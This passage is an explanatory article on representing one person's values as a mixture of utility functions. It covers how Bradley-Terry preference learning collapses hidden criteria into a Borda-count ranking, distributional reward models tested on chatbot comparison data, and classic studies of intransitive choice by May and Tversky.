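# Modelling one person's values as a mixture of several utility functions

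## What it means for one person to have several utility functions

In economics and decision theory, a utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that are better by some standard. Theorists usually describe a person with one such function, but a mixture uses several, perhaps one for comfort and one for health, together with an account of how they produce the person's choices. The idea is attractive because people have conflicting wants, and a single number per option cannot show which want led to a choice.

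Most formal work still uses a single utility function. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the field's dominant approach, in both theory and practice, as equating a person's values with their preferences, which are often called "reward" or "utility".

### What a single utility function requires

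A menu is the set of options open to a person at the moment of choosing. A person's choices fit a single utility function when one assignment of numbers to options gives the person's pick the highest number on every menu. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that any transformation that keeps the order of the numbers also keeps the preferences, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same chooser as scores of 300, 20 and 1. These numbers are ordinal because only their order matters. When the gaps between the numbers also carry meaning, the utility is cardinal, and theorists usually measure the gaps by asking how the person would choose between lotteries.

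A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they contain no cycles. Someone who prefers the sofa to a walk, and a walk to the gym, must not prefer the gym to the sofa, because the sofa's utility would then have to be both higher and lower than the gym's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how a cycle can arise without carelessness. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive. The classic objection to such preferences is that a dealer could charge the shopper a few cents for each swap and hand back the original box at the end.

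Another requirement is that removing options the person didn't pick must not change their choice. If a person picks the walk from a menu of sofa, walk and gym, they must still pick the walk when the gym is shut. Decision theorists call this property alpha. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) states the standard result that, for someone who picks exactly one option from every menu, a single ranking can explain all the choices if and only if property alpha holds.

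It even rules out cycles by itself. Suppose a person picks sofa over walk, walk over gym and gym over sofa, and is then offered all three. Whichever one the person picks, one of the other two beats it head to head, so removing the third option makes the person switch. An observer who has seen choices from only a few menus can't use this argument and has to check for cycles separately. Ties need a further rule, property beta: if two options tie for best on a small menu, then on a larger menu either both are among the best or neither is.

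People break property alpha for ordinary reasons. In an example Kalai and colleagues take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Perhaps the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen and trusts only a good kitchen to cook steak. Explaining both choices requires two rankings of the dishes, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for the rest.

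### Learning a utility from noisy choices

A preference learner is a person or program that infers what someone values from their choices. It cannot expect the conditions above to hold exactly, since people lose concentration and waver between options they like about equally. The usual remedy is to treat each choice as partly random. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the chance of picking option a over option b rises with its lead in utility:

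P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the two utilities and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the utilities affects the probability. Two options with equal utility split the choices evenly. A difference of 1 gives the better option about 73% of the choices, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The learner can therefore estimate the size of the difference from how often a person goes against their usual preference, whereas a ranking gives only the order of the options.

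*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting the model, which is to find the utilities that make the observed comparisons most probable. The formula contains one function u, so the learner returns one function however many the person used. If the person judged some pairs by comfort and others by health, and the data do not record which, the criterion behind each choice is hidden. The learner then combines both criteria into one score, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this score ranks the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning against the others.

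### Weighted sums and switching

A primitive utility function is one of several basic utility functions that the same person holds, each expressing a single aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that a utility function can give high scores both to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but cannot express that a person values the vaccine because it prevents flu. On this view, vaccination doesn't warrant a primitive utility of its own, and health might not either. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. Anyone building a mixture has to stop tracing values back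 to more basic ones at some point, and where to stop is partly a modelling decision.

Suppose the modeller treats comfort and health as the primitive utilities, and the person has three ways to spend an evening. The table gives each option's score on both utilities, then shows the results when comfort has a weight of 0.6 and health 0.4, under two interpretations of the weights.

| Option | Comfort | Health | Weighted total | Share of evenings if the person switches |
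|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Walk | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| Gym | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

In the weighted-sum model, every choice maximises the same weighted total of the primitive utilities. The walk scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7, against 6 for the sofa and 4 for the gym, so this person walks every evening. The walk would still score highest with any comfort weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the remaining weight on health.

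In the switching model, each choice maximises one primitive utility, which varies with mood, occasion or menu. If the person maximises comfort on 60% of evenings and health on the rest, they take the sofa on the comfort evenings and the gym on the others. They never walk, because the walk is always second best. With the same two utilities and the same numbers, 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted-sum chooser always walks. In the weighted-sum model the numbers fix how much health makes up for a loss of comfort, whereas in the switching model they are frequencies, and the person never trades one aim against the other. Writers use "mixture" for both models, so it helps to check which one they mean.

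Someone who chooses by a weighted sum of utilities satisfies every consistency condition for a single utility function, because the weighted sum is itself a utility function. Benavoli and Azzimonti likewise note that adding up one person's utilities in their models gives the single-utility model. This person's choices from a fixed set of options therefore need not reveal that they have two aims, comfort and health. Modelling the aims separately becomes useful when something changes, for instance when a doctor's warning raises the weight on health, or when there is a new option that the learner can score on comfort and health but has never seen the person choose.

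A person who switches between utility functions chooses consistently within any one mood but looks erratic across several. On one comfort evening, this person would pick the sofa over a walk, and on another, a walk over the gym. On a health evening with only the gym and the sofa available, the person picks the gym, so the recorded choices form a cycle.

The person's erratic choices still follow a pattern. They choose a walk over the sofa on the 40% of evenings when they choose by health, and a walk over the gym on the 60% when they choose by comfort. When the sofa and the gym are both available, they never walk. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) proves that this must happen whenever choices come from exactly two fixed rankings with fixed probabilities. If a person picks an option with different frequencies from two menus, and both frequencies are below one, the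 option must be winning under a different ranking on each menu. When the menus are combined, something beats it under each ranking. The two rankings might belong to a "cool" self that takes the long view and a "hot" self that gives in to temptation, or to the same shopper with time to spare and in a hurry.

The models also require different information. A switching chooser needs only a ranking under each aim, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the behaviour if the order stays the same. A weighted sum also depends on the sizes of the scores. If the walk's comfort score drops from 7 to 5, the comfort ranking stays the same, but the walk's total falls to 5.8, just below the sofa's 6, and the person who always chose the walk now always chooses the sofa. Anyone who proposes a weighted sum therefore needs to explain where the sizes of the scores come from.

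The weakness of switching is that it can explain too much. Kalai and colleagues allow a person to apply a different ranking to different menus, and they show that N options never require more than N − 1 rankings, whatever the person picks from each menu. With three ways to spend an evening, two rankings will fit any pattern of choices. When there are many options, most patterns need the full N − 1 rankings, so a fit with only a few is some evidence that the rankings are real. Kalai and colleagues concede that counting rankings is crude. Their diner's two rankings are persuasive partly because the rule for switching between them is so simple.

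### Where the idea comes from

The modern form of the weighted sum comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed in the 1970s. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is a manuscript they circulated of the book that became *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The method is to score the options on each attribute separately, rescale each set of scores from 0 to 1, and then find the constants that combine them.

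Adding utilities is not always valid. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) states when a simple formula is enough. Suppose a person's preferences among gambles on comfort don't depend on their level of health, and their preferences among gambles on health don't depend on their level of comfort. Then their overall utility is either a weighted sum of the two scores or a multiplicative form, which also includes the product of the scores. Someone who gets more out of comfort when in good health would need the multiplicative form. Keeney adds that these forms can be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold precisely.

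Keeney and Raiffa meant their approach to help people who want to think hard about a difficult decision. In their preface, they describe it as prescriptive rather than descriptive, because most people do not reason this way. A preference learner built on the assumption that its subject maximises a weighted sum treats this advice as a description of behaviour, so it needs evidence about how people behave that the advice did not need.

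Philosophers approached the subject by studying conflict within a person. Levi (1986), in *Hard Choices*, denied that a person always has a single ranking of their values, and held that people often have to choose without resolving the conflict. A year earlier, Jon Elster had brought together philosophers, psychologists and economists in a collection on the multiple self. They asked whether a person is better thought of as divided, and whether the tools for studying conflict between people also work for conflict within one person.

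*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) brought the case against the single function to AI research. Its best example is a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that this gets them the tray with two. A learner that infers preferences directly from behaviour would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also argues that a utility function does not distinguish wanting a thing from liking it, does not explain how values change, and gives no guidance on new cases, because it omits the reasons behind a preference.

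Only some of these complaints are reasons to use a mixture. Several utility functions can represent a conflict between aims and at least some of the reasons for a choice, but they do not explain how values change unless someone adds a theory of how the weights change. Sotala's own proposal treats values as mental concepts that carry good or bad feeling, not as a mixture of utility functions.

Much of the mathematics in this area was developed for groups. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) explains why it also applies to one person. Someone choosing dinner who cares about taste but has been told to cut down on salt and sugar has three preference rankings to combine, which is formally the same problem as combining the rankings of three people. Manzini and Mariotti likewise offer their two-state model for one conflicted individual, a two-person household or a population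 of two types. A theorem that holds in one of these settings holds in the others, but evidence is harder to gather for a single person. A researcher can watch each member of a household shop alone, but the nearest equivalent for one person with two aims is to offer a menu whose options differ in only one respect.

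## How a single fitted utility misleads

Suppose a preference learner fits one utility function to the person who chooses by comfort on 60% of evenings and by health on the rest. The learner sees many choices between two options, but not the mood behind each one. Comfort ranks the sofa first, the walk second and the gym third, and health reverses that order. The data therefore show the person choosing the sofa over the walk, the walk over the gym and the sofa over the gym, each 60% of the time.

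### What the learner returns

No set of utilities makes the Bradley-Terry model fit this person's choices exactly. The person picks the sofa over the walk 60% of the time and the walk over the gym 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 in each case. In the model these odds multiply, so the person should pick the sofa over the gym at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time. The person does so only 60% of the time.

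The best fit is therefore a compromise. If the list covers the three pairs equally often, the sofa gets a utility of about 0.27, the walk 0 and the gym −0.27, where the zero point is arbitrary. These utilities predict that the sofa beats the walk 57% of the time and the gym 63% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the method always finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted frequencies are closest to the observed ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

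A single fitted utility normally misfits the choices somewhat when the criterion is hidden. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce a mixture of several. But the misfit can be small. In this example it is about three percentage points, and an observer would need a few hundred choices from each pair to distinguish it from chance.

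The table compares the fitted utilities with the person's average utility, which weights comfort by 0.6 and health by 0.4. It also gives each option's Borda count.

| Option | Borda count | Fitted utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0.567 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Walk | 0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Gym | 0.433 | −0.27 | 4 |

The learner recommends the sofa, although the walk has the higher average utility. Most of the literature uses average utility as its standard, which assumes that the comfort and health scores share a scale.

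### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the fitted utility ranks options by Borda count, which predicts this result. The theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and can assign any utility to each option. Their count includes a comparison of each option with itself, worth half a win, so the sofa's count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567. Without the self-comparisons, the three counts are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which give the same ranking.

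The proof turns on what must be true at the best fit. If nudging one option's utility up or down would make the data more probable, the learner hasn't finished. Setting the effect of a small nudge to zero gives one equation for each option a:

sum over c of predicted P(a over c) = sum over c of observed P(a over c)

where c runs over the other options. Each option's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins, even if the individual pairs are off. The sofa's predicted 57% and 63% add up to 120%, and so do its two observed 60% results. The remaining step is that raising an option's utility raises its predicted chance against every opponent. An option with more wins in total must therefore have a higher utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large utilities, because an option that never loses would otherwise have no best-fitting value.

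Much of this mathematics is old. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the matching of predicted and observed wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments, and find nearly the present form of the theorem in a 2009 paper on voting. The 2023 work applied it to training AI systems and defined "hidden context" broadly, as anything that affects a choice but that the learner does not observe, such as who is choosing or the aim behind the choice. In voting terms, the two aims are two blocs of voters, and comfort has 60% of the votes.

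Bradley-Terry fitting was still the predominant method in 2026. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which also discards how often each option was chosen. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to one that ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The sofa wins two contests, the walk one and the gym none, so the sofa still comes first.

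### Direction without strength

The learner goes wrong because a choice shows which option the person preferred but not by how much. The sofa scores 3 points higher than the walk on a comfort evening, and the walk scores 7 points higher on a health evening. Comfort evenings occur 60% of the time and health evenings 40%, so the sofa's weighted advantage is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the walk's is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The walk is therefore better by 1 point on average. The list of choices leaves out the size of each preference and shows only that the person chose the sofa 60 times for every 40 walks.

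Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of choices reveals strength of preference when a person's inconsistency comes from noise that matters less as the gap between the options grows. For the switching chooser, however, the 60% is the share of evenings on which comfort decides, and it would stay at 60% if the sofa were a hundred times more comfortable. A single fitted utility represents this frequency of moods as a difference in value. For the same reason, a platform that learns from impulsive clicks gives the most weight to whichever aim produces the most clicks.

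Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain the loss by comparing average utility with the Borda count. Average utility is an option's mean score across the hidden contexts. The Borda count first replaces each score with the share of options that score lower in that context, then takes the mean. The walk ranks in the middle under both aims, so its Borda count is middling whether its score of 7 is just below the top option's score or just above the bottom option's.

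Suppose the walk scored 5 on both aims instead of 7. The person would make the same choices, but the walk's average would drop to 5, and the sofa, at 6, would be the better recommendation. A learner that has only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no procedure that works from comparisons alone can always recover even the order of the average utilities, however much data it has. In their example, option a always scores 0, while option b scores 3 in one context and −1 in the other. The contexts are equally likely, so b averages 1. If b's scores were 1 and −3 instead, it would average −1, but the person would still pick it half the time.

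This result does not depend on people choosing perfectly within each mood. Halpern and colleagues explain that the obstacle remains unless the chance of picking an option rises linearly with its lead in utility. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so doubling a large lead hardly changes how often the option is chosen.

They also report how large the loss can be when each of many people gives one comparison. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how sharply choices follow utility. For large η, the best option's average utility can be about η times that of the Borda winner, or more. No rule that uses the comparisons can guarantee a factor much below η/2. More reliable choosers make the problem worse, because someone who nearly always picks the better option gives no sign of how much better it is.

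In some models, the learner systematically gives too little weight to strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies people whose utilities are weighted sums of an option's features. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the standard fit returns a weighted average of the people's preferences in which those with the firmest views count least. In the paper's simplest example, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30% dislike it by some larger amount. The learner recommends the option however strongly the minority dislikes it. The equivalent for one person would be mildly enjoying a late drink on most evenings and bitterly regretting it on the rest.

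A single fitted utility can misrank options even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. The first scores 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6. The second scores 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. The third always scores 2. The second option beats the third so often that its Borda count is 0.6, against 0.57 for the first. The learner therefore ranks the second option on top, even though it loses to the first 60% of the time and has less than half its average utility.

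Asking for ratings instead of choices would avoid the error in principle. If the person rated each option on many random evenings, a standard least-squares fit would return the averages of 6, 7 and 4. The difficulty is that a given rating has to mean the same thing in both moods.

### How the other options change the answer

The Borda count of an option depends on its opponents, so the learner's ranking of the sofa and the walk depends on what else is in the data. Suppose the data also includes comparisons with a walk in the rain, which scores 5 on comfort and 5 on health. The ordinary walk beats it every time, while the sofa beats it only on comfort evenings. With four options, the sofa's count is 0.575 and the walk's is 0.625, so the learner now recommends the walk, even though the person still picks the sofa over the walk on 60% of evenings.

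The ranking from a single fitted utility can depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user judge three responses. When the third response's share of the comparisons rises from 2% to 4%, the response with the highest average utility loses first place to another. The ranking depends on the mix of comparisons even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues add that chatbot data are especially prone to this problem, since a language model produces many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy is another response for the others to be compared with.

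Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as the options and political leaning as the hidden context. The Borda count put the third answer first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons was enough to change the Borda winner. These estimates, which are for groups of people, show that the discrepancy can arise with realistic preferences, but not how often it arises within one person.

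Social choice theorists often say the Borda count favours compromise, and Shirali and colleagues give an example in which it picks medium-length summaries that no group strongly wants. In the sofa example, the learner instead passes over a compromise that is nearly as good as the best option under both aims. The count gives a good compromise and a poor one the same score when both come second, so correcting for a bias towards compromise would make some cases worse.

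### When the error disappears

An option's utility on a given occasion is its average utility plus a deviation caused by the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if these deviations are independent across options and all follow the same distribution, the fitted utility ranks the options by their average utility. The proof also requires that small differences between deviations be possible, which common distributions such as the normal allow. Random slips of attention might satisfy these conditions, because they add the same kind of noise to every comparison and favor no option.

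A conflict between aims usually violates the assumption that options' utilities deviate from their averages independently and with the same distribution. On comfort evenings, the sofa is 4 points above its average and the gym 4 below. On health evenings, the sofa is 6 below and the gym 6 above. The walk stays at its average on both. The deviations differ in size between options, and they are correlated because one change of mood shifts both the sofa and the gym. The standard method is therefore most reliable when the hidden variation is noise, and it isn't guaranteed to be reliable when the variation comes from a mixture.

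Aouad and colleagues found a weaker condition. Their method fits utilities that correctly predict the direction of as many choices as possible, regardless of how confident each prediction is. It recovers the order of the averages if the deviations are symmetric, meaning a person is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and if each choice also contains Bradley-Terry noise. In a simulation with language-model "digital twins" of real users, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the sofa example, where the sofa's deviations are lopsided, at plus 4 on 60% of evenings and minus 6 on 40%. Because the method follows the direction of most choices, it would still rank the sofa above the walk.

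Regardless of these conditions, if every hidden context favours the same option in a pair, so does the fitted utility, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves. The ordinary walk beats the walk in the rain under both aims. Under each aim it therefore also beats everything that the walk in the rain beats, so its Borda count must be higher. A single utility function can therefore still help rule out options that are worse on every aim.

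Even this guarantee holds only if each option's utility can be adjusted independently. Practical learners instead compute an option's utility from its features, so that they can score options they have never seen. Halpern and colleagues prove that when the utility must be a weighted sum of features, the best fit can reverse a unanimous preference. The same weights must be used for every comparison, so the learner may get the unanimous pair wrong in order to fit the others better.

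### A test on chatbot data

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the Borda theorem on artificial data, where they knew the true utilities. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option a of 0.8 or more was worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, so every option's average utility equalled its number. The fitted utilities followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average. The Borda count gives the options at 0.9 and 0.4 the same score, although the first has more than twice the average utility of the second.

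Their main experiment used comparisons of chatbot answers published by the AI company Anthropic. Human raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. At first, the criterion was not well hidden, because the pairs judged for harm mostly began with users trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a model could predict the criterion from the user's message. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between raters and researchers.

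They then used the standard method to train three utility functions, one on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. For the test, they collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. The function trained on harmlessness scored the unsafe answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the one trained on helpfulness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

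On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model identified the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. Some mixing of the criteria was therefore necessary, but label counts determined the trade-off between them, and nobody had decided how much helpfulness should make up for harm.

The experiment applies to one person only by analogy, because its labels came from many raters and a language model, and the researchers deliberately hid the criterion. It does show that a single fitted utility can mislead even without disagreement between people, since two criteria are enough to cause the problem and one person can hold both.

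### Learning a distribution for each option

To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a probability distribution over utilities for each option rather than a single utility. The spread of the distribution represents the effect of the hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each option a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, it treats each option's utility as an independent draw, and the option with the higher draw wins:

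P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For each option, the categorical version estimates the probability of each of ten evenly spaced utility levels. Unlike a normal distribution, it can describe an option that is excellent under one aim and terrible under another.

The distributions provide a measure of how much the hidden context matters. Explained variance, written r², compares the variation in mean utility between options with the average variation within an option:

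r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

An r² of 1 means that the options' observed features account for all the variation in utility. If a learner had the true distributions in the evening example, the variance of the means would be about 1.6 and the average variance within an option would be 16, so r² would be only 0.09.

On the chatbot data, the mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 with the helpfulness labels, 0.77 with the harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. The categorical version's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had their lowest r² on the combined data, which indicated that something was missing from it, although neither version had information about what was missing. No single r² value can serve as a warning threshold, because 0.53 came from the combined labels in the mean-and-variance version and from the harmlessness labels alone in the categorical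 version. The measure is useful for comparing datasets under the same version of the method.

To make the scoring risk-averse, the researchers judged each answer by a utility near the bottom of its distribution, the level it would fall below only 1% of the time. A very helpful but harmful answer has a wide range of utilities, so its score drops sharply. The table gives the results for all the models.

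| Model | Training labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single utility | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single utility | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

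The risk-averse scoring reduced the error rate, with little or no loss of helpfulness. Learning distributions did not reduce it by itself, since both distributional models did worse than the single utility function when scored by their means.

Risk aversion suits this test because the bad outcome, a harmful answer, is at the bottom of the range. It is a cautious policy and does not recover average utility. Given the true distributions from the evening example, a risk-averse chooser would pick the walk, because it never scores below 7, while the sofa and the gym sometimes score 0. The chooser would still pick the walk if it scored 1 on both aims, even though the sofa's average would then be six times as high.

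### Which scores belong together

Storing a separate distribution of values for each option leaves out how those values are related. The sofa is worth 10 on comfort evenings and 0 on health evenings, and the gym is the reverse. Separate distributions can record that the sofa is worth 10 on 60% of evenings and the gym on 40%, but not that these are different evenings. If the person plans to spend an hour on each, the plan is always worth 10, because one half of it always suits the mood. A learner that treats the two values as independent would wrongly rate the plan as risky, worth 0 on 24% of evenings and 20 on another 24%.

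Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raised this objection about groups of people in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They showed that a learner with separate distributions can fail to distinguish a sequence of events that treats two groups fairly from one that gives everything to one group. They accept that losing this distinction does little harm when the system judges one answer at a time. It matters for plans with several choices, and a person's aims usually last longer than one choice.

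An alternative is to learn a set of complete utility functions, each of which scores every option. The procedure starts with a pool of random candidate functions and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it keeps only the candidates that get it right, skipping the comparison if every remaining candidate gets it wrong. The survivor goes into the next pool, and the procedure repeats with a new random order, adding small random changes to the candidates between rounds. Each survivor tends to reflect the criterion behind the choices that came early in its order, such as comfort or health, even though the method needs no labels for the criteria.

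On the same jailbreak test, this method scored the unsafe answer higher in 17.6% of pairs when it averaged over the set of functions, compared with 25.1% for the single utility function. With cautious scoring, the figure was 15.0%, slightly worse than the risk-averse categorical model's 13.4%, a difference of three pairs out of 187. The test is a poor way to settle the dispute because it evaluates single answers, where keeping each criterion's scores together should matter least. The result was clearer on the artificial data from 2023, where the method recovered a separate utility function for each of the two hidden contexts.

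Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to recover how the options' utilities vary together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution over three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise frequencies. Choices from menus of three can distinguish these combinations. In the evening example, the pairwise results are ambiguous even for a model without correlations. The mean-and-variance model can match the three 60% results as closely as we like by making the sofa's utility vary widely while the walk's and the gym's hardly vary, or equally well by giving nearly all the variation to the gym. Both fits are wrong, because the sofa's and the gym's utilities both vary, in opposite directions.

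Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also pointed out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that comparisons cannot fix the scale of the spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. This rescaling does not affect explained variance or the risk-averse ranking, since all their terms grow together, but the size of a spread has no meaning by itself. Fang and colleagues therefore add two coarse labels to each answer, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. The probabilities of meeting the two standards determine the answer's mean and standard deviation. The method improved on earlier ones across four datasets in which raters often disagreed. However, the labels came from other AI models, so the scale of the spread depended on how those models rated quality.

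Even an accurate spread would not reveal its cause. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous comparisons that split evenly, with no option to abstain. The split could come from people who all choose at random, from two firm and opposed camps, or from people who have no preference but must answer. Asking the same person twice reveals the firm camps, since their members repeat their answers, and allowing people to abstain reveals those with no preference. When the two camps are moods of one person, the question has to be repeated before the mood changes.

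## Telling a conflict of values from noise, mistakes and missing context

A person whose choices don't fit a single utility function may have competing aims, but they may also choose partly at random, keep making the same kind of mistake, or respond to something in the situation that the learner did not record. Any of these can lower the explained variance, so that measure can't be used to tell them apart.

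| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Question that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Reversals are most common between options of similar value, and the majority choices fit one ranking | Do reversals become rarer when one option improves or more is at stake? |
| Error or bias | Choices miss the person's aim in the same direction each time | Does the person choose differently once the false belief or temptation is gone? |
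| Missing context | Choices look erratic together but fit one ranking within each circumstance | Does recording the circumstance make the choices predictable? |
| Competing aims | Choices are steady when options differ in one respect and conflict when they differ in several | Do the choices follow separate rankings, such as one for comfort and one for health? |

More than one explanation can be true of the same choice. If a learner does not record tiredness, someone who takes the sofa whenever they are tired will look erratic. Missing context explains this, but a conflict of values may also be involved, because tiredness may make comfort matter more to them.

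### A cycle from three criteria

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May argued that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes his early experiment on people whose choices form a cycle, in which he asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

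| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A student is choosing among three people, A, B and C. A is more intelligent and richer than B, B is more intelligent and better looking than C, and C is better looking and richer than A. If the student prefers whoever wins on two of the three criteria, they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although each criterion alone gives a consistent ranking.

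Of the 62 students, 17 chose in a cycle, and all 17 produced this cycle rather than the opposite one. May took this as evidence that the 17 were deciding by majority. The other 45 had consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

Careless slips explain these numbers poorly. If every student had a consistent ranking and was equally likely to slip on each comparison, the expected share producing May's cycle would be at most 4 in 27, or about nine of the 62, whatever the slip rate.

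Switching between criteria fits May's results much better. If each student judged each pair by one criterion picked at random, A would beat B two times in three, and so would B against C and C against A. About 18 of 62 such students would produce May's cycle and two would produce the opposite one, which is close to the 17 and 0 that May found. Switching can't explain all the results either, since it predicts only about nine rankings by intelligence, and May found 21. But the count of cycles does not show whether the 17 students counted all three criteria each time or switched between them. Asking them again would have helped, because a student who counts all three repeats the cycle every time, while one who picks a criterion at random for each pair repeats it about 30% of the time.

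Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that the experiment was informal, that the choices were hypothetical and that most of the students did not decide by majority. They still defend majority rule as reasonable in some circumstances. If one option beats another on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, and there is no measure of how large the differences are, it is very tempting to call it better overall. But with twelve options, even requiring a win on eleven criteria can produce a cycle. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, gets May's pattern by comparing three universities on publications, teaching and external impact.

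### Tversky's gambles

May's students answered each question once, so nobody could check whether their cycles were stable. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked the same people the same questions about five gambles many times. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see.

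Tversky expected some people to ignore those small differences between neighbouring gambles in the list and take the bigger prize. When the gambles were far apart, the difference in chance would be obvious, and the same people would take the better chance. Following this rule down the list produces a cycle.

In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates seemed to choose this way. These eight went on to choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make the repeats hard to remember. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

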